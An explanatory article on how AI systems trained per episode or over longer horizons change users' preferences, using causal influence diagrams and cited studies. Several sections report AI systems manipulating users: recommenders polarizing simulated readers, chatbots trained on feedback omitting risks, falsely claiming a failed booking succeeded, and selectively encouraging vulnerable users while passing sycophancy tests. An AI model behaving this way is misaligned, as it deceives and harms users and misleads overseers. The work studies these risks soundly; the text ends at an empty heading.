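# Incidental and incentivized changes in user preferences when AI systems optimize one episode at a time

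## Episodes, objectives and preferences that change

Training scores the articles a recommender system shows or the replies a chatbot writes, then adjusts the system to make high-scoring behavior more common. The scoring often covers a short interaction, such as one recommendation or one conversation, but the same person may use the system for years. People's preferences change over those years, partly because of what the system showed them. AI alignment researchers study how to make AI systems act as people want. They ask when training encourages a system to cause these changes, and when the changes happen only because training doesn't discourage them.

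Suppose a company trains a news feed only to maximize the chance that the reader clicks the next headline. A new reader is interested in local politics, football, astronomy and cooking. Football headlines get slightly more clicks than the others, so the feed shows more football. The reader gets to know the clubs and players, which makes the next football story more interesting, and loses interest in astronomy, which now rarely appears. A year later, the reader clicks on football and little else. Training gave the feed the same reward for a click whether the reader's tastes were broad or narrow, and no extra reward for showing headlines that narrowed them.

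Simulated users can behave much like this invented reader. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, trained one recommender to maximize long-run engagement and another to maximize only immediate engagement. Both drove users' tastes toward a single spot, though the short-sighted recommender did so less. Its total engagement was 5.71 when judged by users' tastes at the time, but only 1.99 when judged by their initial tastes. The simulation favored such shifts, because its users drift toward preferences they expect to be easier to satisfy and the researchers chose a setting in which shifting tastes would benefit the recommender. It shows that the effect is possible, but not how large it is on any real platform.

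### Policies, rewards and the end of an episode

A *policy* is the rule that takes a system from what it has observed to what it does next; for the feed, from a click history to a headline. A *reward* is the number that training tries to make large. The *horizon*, written H, is how many steps of reward the objective adds up. Many objectives also shrink later rewards by a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, so that the quantity to maximize is

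r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

with H terms in all. If γ is 0.9, a click ten steps ahead counts for about 0.35 of a click now. If γ is 0, only the present click counts.

An *episode* is the stretch of interaction over which training adds up this sum. An action gets credit for rewards that follow it within the episode, but not for later ones. Take two headlines, each with a 10% chance of a click, and suppose the second also starts a habit that leads to 20 extra clicks over the next month. If the episode is a single click, both headlines score 0.1 and training favors neither. If the episode is the whole month and rewards are not discounted, the scores are 0.1 and 20.1. Training that gives no credit for rewards after the current episode is called *per-episode* or *myopic* optimization.

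In the one-click case, the headlines tie only because each has a 10% chance of a click. If the habit-forming headline had a 10.1% chance, one-click training would favor it, however large its later effect and whether that effect was good or bad for the reader. A per-episode objective doesn't count what happens after the episode, so it does nothing to prevent later side effects.

In this literature, "horizon" can also mean planning depth, which is how far ahead a system looks each time it makes a new plan. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) separates planning depth from episode length. The two can lead to different behavior. For example, suppose one action gives a small reward and can be repeated forever, while another gives a larger reward once and nothing afterwards. In a ten-step episode, the best policy takes the first action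 nine times and the second on the last step. A system that looks ten steps ahead but replans at every step never reaches the last step of its plan, so it never takes the larger reward. Here, "horizon" means episode length unless the text says otherwise.

### How long an episode is in practice

Recommenders have mostly optimized over short episodes. *Save, Revisit, Retain (2025)*, a paper on a system at the image-sharing site Pinterest, describes typical recommenders as focused on immediate measures such as click-through rate. The social network X scores each post individually. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, found that the code X released in 2025 builds the main timeline by gathering some 1,700 candidate posts and using ranking models to predict how the user will engage with each one. A later version, from January 2026, also ranks by predicted engagement, using a model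 adapted from the language model Grok-1, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reported that X published its working weights in August 2026 and that copying a post's link counts forty times as much as a like. How X trains the predictors is harder to establish. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where the 2025 code depends on models, lists or settings that X did not release, and the ranking components were among the least open to inspection.

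Pinterest now also uses rewards that cover whole sessions. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward that adds up the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow a recommended image until the session ends, giving earlier ones more weight. The company uses rewards of this kind for its home feed, search, related images and notifications, alongside signals for immediate actions.

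Pinterest would ideally maximize return visits, with a reward of 1 whenever the user comes back within a set time, summed and discounted. But return signals are sparse, arrive late, and are hard to trace to any one recommendation, so Wang and colleagues searched their records for behavior within a session that predicts a return. Users whose sessions ran past five minutes, for example, returned about 2.2 hours sooner at the median than users with shorter ones, a correlation that may or may not be causal. The session reward gives credit only for what happens within the session, but the engineers chose it with later return visits in mind.

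Netflix's GenRec, a ranker built on a large language model, fits the definition of per-episode optimization only loosely. It orders the catalog for one request at a time, but its training gives more weight to a viewing if separate models judge it to be of a kind that goes with members returning or staying engaged. The weights therefore bring a forecast of later behavior into training. In *GenRec*, Li, Houthooft and colleagues (2026) report a four-week trial on about a tenth of Netflix traffic. They put off full reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) because of its cost.

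The quantity in a system's reward is a better guide to the length of its episodes than the number of items it picks at once. In 2016 YouTube chose each video by how much watch time it predicted for the whole session. Each choice looks like a one-step decision, but the predicted watch time depends on all the videos still to come. Carroll and colleagues (2024) prove that if a company keeps deploying such a system, recording what happens and retraining the predictor on the new data, then with accurate enough predictions the system converges on the policy that reinforcement learning over the full session would find. They add that real platforms are messier than the proof, with shifting audiences and imperfect estimates.

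For chatbots, an episode has usually been one reply. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning (2025)* describes the common training algorithms for language models as tuned for the quality of the immediate response. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties (2026)* describes the procedure, in which the model writes the next reply in a conversation taken from a dataset, and a reward model (a second network that stands in for human ratings) scores that reply. The paper notes that models trained this way are known to improve the current turn at the expense of the conversation as a whole.

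The same paper also trains on longer episodes, in which the chatbot talks with a simulated user and the reward is the average score of its replies. Other researchers reward only the outcome. *Iterative Policy Optimization (2025)* treats a customer conversation as one discounted sequence and gives a reward only for events such as a purchase or a solved problem. *One Model, All Roles (2026)* also bases its reward on how the conversation ends. These are published research methods, so we can't infer from them how any particular commercial chatbot was trained. The training of OpenAI's 2022 model InstructGPT is better documented, and Carroll and colleagues class its method as myopic, at least on one reading of the method.

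Even the longest of these episodes ends when the conversation does. Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening for a year has hundreds of episodes with it, and training on single conversations doesn't reward the model for effects that carry over from one to the next.

### A user whose wants are part of the state

The standard model for problems of this kind is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and one reward function that scores what happens. With only one reward function, the standard of evaluation never changes, so an MDP is a poor model of people, whose preferences can change over a year.

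The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues therefore defines a *dynamic-reward* MDP. At each moment, the user has a *cognitive state* θ, which includes everything that affects their evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ(s, a, s′), the value that a user in state θ places on action a when it takes the world from state s to state s′. The transition rule gives the joint probability of the next world state and the next cognitive state, given the current pair and the action. An action can change θ, after which the user may evaluate the same action differently.

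In their example, a man called Bob would rate a push toward conspiracy theories at −100 in his natural state, but at +100 once he has become a conspiracy theorist. No policy is best by both standards, and the mathematics does not determine which standard is right.

The notation also makes the news feed easier to see through. The reader begins in θ₀, with broad tastes. The feed shows a football story, the reader's click supplies a reward that reflects θ₀, and the reader moves to θ₁, slightly keener on football. When the episode is one click, the whole objective is

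R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁)

and θ₁ appears nowhere in it. When the episode is two clicks, the objective gains a second term, scored by θ₁, and the first headline now affects that term by changing the reader. An incentive to change the reader can come in through that extra term. All this assumes that tastes move only after the system has counted the click. If a headline can change the reader's evaluation before the click registers, even a one-click episode may reward the change.

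θ packs a good deal into one symbol. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. A click probably tells a company most about the short-term wants. The football reader may still value being a well-informed citizen, and a feed that learns only from clicks has little to go on there.

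### Measuring a shift against a baseline

A *preference shift* is a change in what a user wants, or in how the user evaluates outcomes, relative to a stated baseline. The definition includes a baseline because people change over a year whether or not they use a news feed, so the size of the change attributed to the feed depends on the alternative used for comparison.

The crudest baseline is the user's initial preferences, but it counts even the changes that come with growing up as shifts. In their 2022 simulations, Carroll and colleagues also tried a random recommender as a stand-in for having no recommender. Its users' tastes drifted toward the region opposite the one that both trained recommenders pushed users toward. The trained systems' effect therefore looks smaller when measured from users' initial preferences than from where those preferences would otherwise have gone.

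The 2024 paper formally defines influence by comparison with an *inaction policy*, which always does nothing. In practice, it is less clear what counts as doing nothing. A blank page is hardly a feed, and a chatbot that stays silent after a question still affects the person who asked. One possible practical baseline is a recommender that doesn't rely on profiling the user, which the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer as at least one of their options. A claim about a preference shift means little without a stated *baseline policy*.

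A large shift in preferences is not necessarily bad. People go to a tutor or a therapist in order to change, and a tutoring program that left its students exactly as curious as the baseline predicted would be disappointing. Kanwal and Tran point out that schools deliberately cultivate fairness and tolerance, and that public health campaigns aim to change what smokers want.

### Whether training rewarded it, and whether it does harm

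Two questions, then, apply to any shift. Did the objective reward the system for causing it? And is the shift harmful? A shift that raises the reward in training is an *incentivized shift*. A shift that the system causes but that adds nothing to that reward is an *incidental shift*. Neither label carries a verdict on harm, and all four combinations occur readily enough:

| | Harmful | Welcome |
|---|---|---|
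| **Incentivized** | A feed trained on a year of clicks narrows its readers' tastes because narrow readers click more | A tutor trained on a term's results gets a student to enjoy algebra, because students who enjoy it score higher |
| **Incidental** | A feed trained on single clicks narrows its readers' tastes as a by-product | A film service trained on single viewings suggests one Korean film, and the viewer acquires a lasting love of Korean cinema |

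The two feeds in the left-hand column could leave a reader in exactly the same condition, but they differ in their training objective. An analyst can study that difference without asking the reader anything, for instance by drawing a causal influence diagram, which is a graph of what affects what and where the reward comes from.

Harm has to be judged from the user's point of view, which is difficult when θ changes. Carroll and colleagues describe a user, Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for junk food. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than nagging does. Alice ends up eating badly and is content with it, though this outcome would have horrified her when she made the request. The objective rewarded this shift, but whether it harmed her depends on whether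 it is judged by her original preferences or her later ones.

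## Preference change that the objective rewards

Suppose a feed is choosing today's headline for a reader who is slightly more likely to click on astronomy (25%) than on football (20%). Tomorrow there is a big match, so the feed will show her a football headline either way. If she sees astronomy today, her tastes stay as they are and she has a 30% chance of clicking tomorrow. If she sees football today, she becomes more interested in football and the chance rises to 50%. When the episode covers both days and each click earns one point, training favors football, because it scores 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 on average and astronomy scores 0.25 + 0.3 = 0.55.

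If the reader saw the football headline today but her tastes tomorrow were what they would have been after astronomy, the total would drop from 0.7 to 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. The shift in her tastes therefore accounts for 0.2 of the 0.7 points, and without it astronomy would have been the better choice.

The same subtraction gives an exact definition of an incentivized shift. Let π be the policy that training favors, b the baseline policy, and J(π) the expected reward over one episode under π. Let J(π, Θ_b) be the expected reward if the system took the same actions but the user's preferences developed as they would have under b. The shift is incentivized if

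J(π) − J(π, Θ_b) > 0

and incidental if the difference is zero or negative. With the astronomy headline as the baseline, the difference here is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. If the episode covers only today, training favors astronomy, and tomorrow's tastes have no effect on either term.

On a real platform, nobody knows these probabilities well enough to calculate the difference. But a graph of causes and effects can sometimes show that the difference must be zero, whatever the probabilities are.

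### Causal influence diagrams

A *causal influence diagram* is a graph in which squares stand for decisions, diamonds for utilities (here, the rewards that training adds up) and circles for everything else. An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second. An arrow into a decision shows what the system can observe before it chooses. The arrows never form a loop.

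Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, used these diagrams to define an *instrumental control incentive*. Roughly, a system has such an incentive on a variable X if its decision can make a difference to its utility by way of X. The formal version relies on a nested counterfactual, which is a what-if inside another what-if. Call the decision D, the total utility U, and the system's observations o. X_d is the value X would have taken if the decision had been d. U_{X_d} is the utility that would follow if X took that value while everything else followed from the decision the system actually made. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy π, some alternative decision d gives

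E_π[U_{X_d} | o] ≠ E_π[U | o]

where E_π is the expected value under π. In the two-day example, X is the reader's taste tomorrow and d is the astronomy headline. The left side is 0.5 and the right side is 0.7, so the incentive exists.

The diagram alone is enough to check whether such an incentive is possible. A diagram allows an incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path from D through X to U, meaning a chain of arrows that all point the same way. If no chain leads from D to X, then X has the same value whatever the decision is, so X_d = X. If no chain leads from X to U, then changing X leaves U as it was. In both cases U_{X_d} = U, so the two sides of the formula are equal and there is no incentive.

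*Incentives from a causal perspective*, an explainer from the same line of research, gives the example of Mr Jones, who cares about his grass. He would like to control the weather, but he has no instrumental control incentive on it because none of his decisions affect it. Conversely, a recommender could greatly influence some part of a user's life that never affects its reward.

Finding a path is less conclusive than finding none. Some set of numbers consistent with the diagram would produce an incentive, but the real numbers may not. For example, the diagram would still have a path from headline to taste to click even if football headlines changed the reader's tastes too little to matter.

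### From many sessions to one

For example, a feed might show one headline per session. In session t, A_t is the headline, θ_t is the reader's tastes, C_t is whether the reader clicks, and R_t is the reward for the click. The headline and the reader's current tastes affect both whether the reader clicks and the reader's tastes in the next session.

The feed's records can't stand in for θ, the user's unobserved tastes, because users with different tastes can have identical records. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) give an example in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. Two students have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, one out of interest in politics and the other because friends appeared in the cover photos. The system has the same records for both, but an article on federal politics is more likely to interest the first student. A diagram without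 a separate node for tastes would therefore leave out part of what causes the next click.

If the company trains the feed on clicks over T sessions, the utility is R_1 + R_2 + … + R_T. The paths from the first headline to the utility include

A_1 → C_1 → R_1

A_1 → θ_2 → C_2 → R_2

A_1 → θ_2 → θ_3 → C_3 → R_3

and so on up to R_T. All the later tastes, from θ_2 to θ_T, lie on at least one of these paths, so the diagram allows an incentive to change any of them.

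If the episode instead ends after the first session, the utility is R_1 alone. The reader is unchanged, and the company may still record later clicks, but training on the first headline no longer counts them. The arrows from θ_2 lead to C_2 and θ_3. C_2 can affect the feed's later choices and R_2, which is no longer part of the utility, while θ_3 affects only session 3 and later. No arrow points backward in time, so no path from θ_2 or any later taste reaches R_1. The only path left from the headline to the utility is A_1 → C_1 → R_1, so the incentive to change later tastes is gone.

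The reader's current tastes, θ_1, do affect R_1. But they were in place before the feed chose the headline, so there is no path from A_1 to θ_1 and no incentive to change them either.

If a session has five headlines and training adds up the clicks on all five, the argument applies only to the reader's tastes after the fifth. The first headline can still increase reward by making the reader more receptive to the other four.

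*MONA* (2025) contains a general proof of this kind. MONA is a training method that optimizes one step at a time but adds a reward for an overseer's approval of each action. Under this method, an action has a control incentive on the state it directly leads to and on the two rewards for that step, but not on any later state or reward. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, an action also has a control incentive on all later states and rewards.

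For the feed, the result depends on a few assumptions about the diagram. As before, the click has to register before the user's tastes change. The reward also has to measure only what happens in the session, which rules out Netflix's training weights. Finally, the company can't select or retrain the feed based on its results over many sessions, because that could reintroduce the incentive through training.

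The criterion is also limited to a single decision, whereas a feed makes thousands. We can apply it to one headline at a time by treating the rule for choosing later headlines as fixed. The journal-length version of *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) extends *Agent Incentives* and outlines how to apply the analysis to several decisions.

Shortening the episode leaves the arrow from A_1 to θ_2 in place, so the feed can still change the reader's tastes as a side effect.

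### How many steps it takes before changing Bob pays

The example of Bob in Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper shows how an incentive can depend on the length of the episode. At each step, the system can show Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. Before he becomes a conspiracy theorist, Bob rates the content −100 and inaction 10. Afterwards, he rates the content 100 and inaction −100. One exposure converts him, and one step of inaction returns him to his natural state. The system's reward is the sum of Bob's ratings, each made in the state he is in at the time.

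| Steps in the episode | Always do nothing | Always show the content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| H | 10H | 100H − 200 |

Leaving Bob alone is better for the system over two steps, but converting him is better over three, and the advantage of converting him grows by 90 with each further step.

The shift over three steps counts as incentivized under the definition above. Suppose the system shows the content three times but Bob stays in his natural state, as he would have if the system had done nothing. He then rates each exposure −100, for a total of −300 instead of 100. The conversion therefore adds 400 points, far more than the 100 lost on the first exposure.

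In the two-step case, the best policy is to do nothing, which leaves Bob unchanged. But if Bob had become a conspiracy theorist before the second step, inaction would have earned −100 at that step instead of 10. So there is still an instrumental control incentive on Bob's state, and it favors keeping him as he is. The formula only requires the two sides to differ, so such an incentive doesn't always favor change.

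Discounting has a similar effect to shortening the episode. If the interaction never ends and each reward counts for γ times as much as the one before it, always showing the content earns −100 + 100γ/(1 − γ), while doing nothing earns 10/(1 − γ). Showing the content is better only when γ is above 0.55. Training with γ = 0.9, an ordinary value, favors converting Bob by a wide margin.

Carroll and colleagues also use the same numbers in a more pleasant example. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes the nudge while tired but appreciates it once she has energy. The incentive to change Diana is exactly as strong as the incentive to change Bob, though many people would welcome the change in her.

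### Long horizons in general

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result about long episodes in their Theorem 1. It covers a finite, deterministic setting in which the user has two possible cognitive states. The user starts in one and moves to the other only if the system takes a particular action in a particular situation it can reach, and the user can't go back afterward. As with Bob, the user rates each step according to the state they are in at the time.

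Let r₁ be the highest long-run average reward per step that any policy can earn without ever changing the user. Let r₂ be the long-run average that some policy can earn once the change has happened. If r₂ is greater than r₁, then over a long enough horizon every optimal policy changes the user.

In the proof, reaching the right situation and taking the action uses a fixed number of steps, and the reward lost in those steps doesn't depend on how long the episode lasts. After that, the system gains about r₂ − r₁ per step, so however large the initial loss is, the total gain exceeds it if the episode is long enough.

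The theorem does not strictly cover Bob's case, because he recovers if the system leaves him alone. His numbers still follow the same pattern, with a fixed loss of 200 and a gain of 90 per step. The theorem also assumes that there are only two cognitive states and that the system's actions have deterministic results, and neither is true of people. It doesn't specify how long is long enough, which for a real user could be ten sessions or more than a lifetime.

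The theorem also uses a broader definition of an incentive than *Agent Incentives* does. Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an incentive for influence whenever all its optimal policies change the user, even if only as a side effect. For example, the action that changes the user might also unlock a better service that the user would have liked just as much before the change. The best policy would then take the action, and r₂ would exceed r₁, though none of the extra reward came from the change in preferences. To call the shift incentivized in the narrower sense, we would still have to hold the user's preferences fixed and check whether the reward fell, as with Bob.

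### What a learning system finds

Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering "learnable" if the system could raise its expected reward by influencing the user's preferences. Training may never find a way to do this, even if one exists. A trained system "exploits" user tampering if, in some situation, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on preferences. In the two-day example, the feed exploits tampering because it would have learned to show astronomy if its recommendations had no effect on tastes.

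The researchers tested this in a simulation of political news. In each episode, a recommender made 30 recommendations to one user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The researchers built in a rule that content from the opposing side makes users more likely to click on content from their own side. They based the rule on studies of polarization on social media but describe it as a great simplification. The five simulated users ranged from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. The strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on either of the others.

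The recommender learned to tamper with every user except the centrist. With the two left-wing users, it inferred their politics in roughly the first quarter of the episode from their responses to centrist and left-wing articles. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on. This polarized them, and the recommender then earned reward from the change by showing them left-wing articles.

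Each right-wing article shown to the strongly left-wing user is initially expected to get about 0.3 fewer clicks than a left-wing one. In an episode of 30 recommendations, the recommender can make up this loss with later clicks. If the episode were a single recommendation, it would include no later clicks, and training would favor the left-wing article.

Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a simple form of Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action, because it provably converges on the best policy. Their result is therefore good evidence that the best policy in their small simulation involves tampering. It is weaker evidence about commercial systems, which use more approximate methods on users whose reactions no one specified in advance.

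### Scoring clicks with a frozen user model

A company can also remove the reward for changing preferences without shortening the episode. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding a recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of the user's actual clicks. The recommendations may still change the user's opinions, but those changes no longer affect the reward. In their diagram, an arrow runs from the recommendation to the influenced opinion, but none runs from the influenced opinion to the utility.

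If the feed in the two-day example used a model of the reader's original tastes, it would give tomorrow's football headline a 30% chance of a click whatever she sees today. Showing football today would then score 0.5 and showing astronomy would score 0.55. The feed would choose astronomy, as it does when the episode is one day long, but it could still plan several days ahead. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) covers the general case, in which training counts only the effects of an action that don't pass through certain protected parts of the world.

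Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object in *Discovering Agents* that the diagram doesn't show where the predictions come from. Companies commonly fit the models that make such predictions to records of how people behaved in response to earlier recommendations.

Suppose the company fits its model to last year's clicks. Readers who saw football one day were more likely to click on it the next, because the headline had changed their tastes. The model may learn this pattern. Given a new reader's original tastes and a two-day plan, it would predict a 50% chance of a click tomorrow if the plan starts with football and 30% if it starts with astronomy. The scores are back to 0.7 and 0.55, and the feed again chooses football. The calculation doesn't use the real reader's later tastes. The reward comes from the changes in last year's readers, which the model predicts will happen again.

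Kenton and colleagues make such dependencies visible by adding a second layer to the diagram. Each variable gets a *mechanism*, a node that represents how the variable responds to its causes. Here, how people react to recommendations shapes the formula for predicted clicks, which shapes the feed's policy. A chain therefore runs from people's reactions to the policy, even though the original diagram has no path from influenced opinions to reward.

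Kenton and colleagues test for goal-directed influence by checking whether the policy would adapt if its actions had different effects. If football headlines stopped making people keener on football, the company would collect different records, which would lead to a different model and a different feed trained on that model. They apply the test to the whole training process because a finished policy usually can't adapt. The old feed would keep showing football until somebody retrained it.

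Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that Everitt and colleagues probably had in mind another way of deriving the predictions that avoids the problem. But the same diagram fits both versions, and only one of them removes the incentive. They conclude that an analysis based on the diagram alone is trustworthy only if nothing else in the system affects the mechanisms of the non-decision variables. The same caution applies to short episodes. If the reward for today's session comes from a model fitted to what users did over the following month, ending the episode today may not remove the incentive.

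Even a model that passes this test will go out of date. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe a user who becomes interested in politics for reasons unrelated to the feed. A recommender using the old model would keep showing this user very little politics. Updating the model would fix that, but it would also incorporate any preference changes the recommender had caused, and separating the two kinds of change is an unsolved problem.

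Judging everything by a person's original preferences can also keep those preferences in place. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the company builds its model, the model gives conspiracy content a score of 100 at every step, so the best policy is to keep showing it. If Bob returns to his natural state and starts to hate the content, the system keeps showing it and converts him again.

An assistant can also change a user's preferences when its objective doesn't reward the change. Carroll and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that maximizes his original preferences will encourage him to write. Once he lives as a poet, he finds that he hates it and rates each further step at −10, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because every step still counts as a success under his original preferences.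 The assistant is rewarded for getting him to write poetry, and the change in his preferences is a side effect.

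## When a per-episode objective still rewards influencing the user

Training on single sessions removes a feed's incentive to change users' tastes only if clicks are recorded before the content can affect those tastes, and if developers don't choose between versions of the feed by their results over many sessions. Chatbot companies often break both conditions. They collect ratings after the user has read the reply, and they compare models by how many users come back. Even if both conditions hold, the objective only determines which behavior training rewards, and the trained policy may still pursue something else.

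### Ratings that follow the influence

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to criticize her business plan, and training rewards the chatbot for a thumbs-up on that one reply. A frank reply leaves her judgment unchanged and has a 50% chance of a thumbs-up. A gushing reply would have only a 40% chance if her judgment stayed the same, because she asked for criticism. But reading that her plan is brilliant makes her more confident in it and less critical of the reply, which raises the chance to 70%. Training therefore favors the gushing reply, even though the episode is only one reply long.

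In the earlier notation, the reward is now

R_θ₁(s₀, a₀, s₁)

with θ₁ in place of θ₀, because the user rates the reply in the state that the reply has put her in. A path runs from the reply through her judgment to the rating. If her judgment had stayed as it was, the gushing reply would have scored 0.4 instead of 0.7. The change in her accounts for the other 0.3, so the shift is incentivized. A shorter episode wouldn't help, since the influence and the rating both belong to the same reply.

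*Sycophancy* is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, even at the expense of accuracy or good advice. A chatbot can be sycophantic without changing the user's opinion. If the user had thought her plan brilliant all along, the gushing reply might have had a 70% chance of a thumbs-up from the start. The chatbot would then be rewarded for matching her opinion, and the difference in the calculation above would be zero. The thumbs-up doesn't show whether the reply changed her opinion or matched it. Most experiments on sycophancy measure how often a model agrees with the user, so they are only indirect evidence that training rewards changing the user's mind.

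Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, came closer to testing influence itself. They repeatedly trained a safety-trained Llama 3 model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, in conversations of one or two turns. In one setting, the user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. A simulated user who goes ahead has a good experience and tends to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks, and far more users went ahead. In another setting, a booking tool fails out of the user's sight. The model learned to claim that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of the trip.

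The researchers call the smoking setup unrealistic because the user has to feel good about a bad decision before the chat ends. They also tried a one-turn therapy setting in which only some users reward harmful encouragement, and the users' background descriptions hint at which ones. Even when these users made up 2% of the total, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement and to behave properly with everyone else. Another language model played the users, so the experiment doesn't measure how many real people respond this way, but it does show that a model can learn through training to find such people if they exist. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Using another model to filter bad conversations out of the training data helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

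### How training makes a chatbot agreeable

Many chatbots go through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The company trains a reward model on people's comparisons of answers, then tunes the chatbot to score well on it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived a condition for when this makes agreement with false beliefs more common. In their idealized version, tuning multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Here r is the learned reward and β is the strength of the optimization. Let g be 1 for a reply that endorses the user's false belief and 0 for any other reply. The share of endorsing replies then changes by

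Cov(g, e^(βr)) / E[e^(βr)]

where the covariance and the average are over the replies of the untuned model. Agreement becomes more common if it tends to go with high reward among the replies that the model already writes.

For example, suppose 30% of the untuned model's replies to a false claim agree with it and get a reward of 1, while the rest correct it and get 0.5. With β = 2, tuning raises the share that agrees to about 54%. If the model is confident enough in the facts that only 1% of its replies agree at the start, the same tuning raises the share to just 2.7%.

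How much people's ratings favor agreement depends on who does the rating and how. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three datasets in which people chose between answers. In one, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where website visitors vote for the answer they prefer, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which sampled raters in five countries. Much of this preference for agreement was harmless because the user was right. But when the user made an invalid moral claim, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 points in Community Alignment.

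An AI judge can also reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues identified values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that were likely to make a judge favor sycophantic replies. When they trained a small Llama model with judges that emphasized these values, it agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when the judges de-emphasized them. No human rated these replies, so the model earned its reward without changing anyone's mind.

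Preference training may also be blamed for more sycophancy than it causes. Before that stage, developers train a model to predict text (pre-training) and then to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning). Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models on three measures of sycophancy after each stage. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

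These open models learned from fixed collections of preferred and rejected answers. A company that trains on its own users' latest ratings could get a larger effect. Still, the result means sycophancy in a finished chatbot isn't proof that it learned to flatter from ratings.

### Training on live user feedback

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had limited sycophancy.

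Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The changes also involved memory and fresher data, so the account doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report a blunter internal diagnosis, that the company had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

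In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It planned to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction instead. That could help, because someone who quits a job on a chatbot's advice may think less of the advice a month later. But a longer horizon can also bring back an incentive to change the user, as it did with Bob.

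Meta has published a more controlled test. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would react to a reply with a heart. They added its score to the existing rewards for helpfulness and safety, with either a small or a larger weight, and tested the resulting chatbots with real users. Heart reactions rose by 9.7% with the small weight and 28% with the larger one. The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell somewhat.

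Users often give a heart as a friendly way to end a conversation. When the researchers optimized the model too heavily, it began adding lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" to its replies. The farewell may put the user in a warmer mood before the rating, which would be influence in the sense of the θ₁ formula. It may also just prompt the user to return a friendly goodbye, and heart counts alone can't distinguish these effects.

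### Incentives that are present but hidden

Meta chose the heart partly because it predicts later activity. New users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. As with Pinterest's session reward, the engineers selected a short-term signal by looking across many interactions. Any process that selects or tunes systems by their results over many episodes is an *outer loop*. It can favor systems that change their users even if each episode's training is perfectly myopic.

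*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines terms for describing incentives. An incentive for some behavior is *present* if the behavior would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would come to show the behavior more often than chance. Otherwise it is *hidden*. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

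Suppose a news feed would get more clicks next month if its users had narrower tastes. If performance means clicks over the long run, there is an incentive to narrow those tastes. Training on single clicks should hide this incentive from the system, but choosing among several feeds by their monthly clicks could reveal it. Even then, the chosen feed may not narrow tastes, for example because the headlines that would do so are too hard to find. On a real platform, it is therefore hard to tell a hidden incentive from one that the system has failed to exploit.

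### Two unit tests

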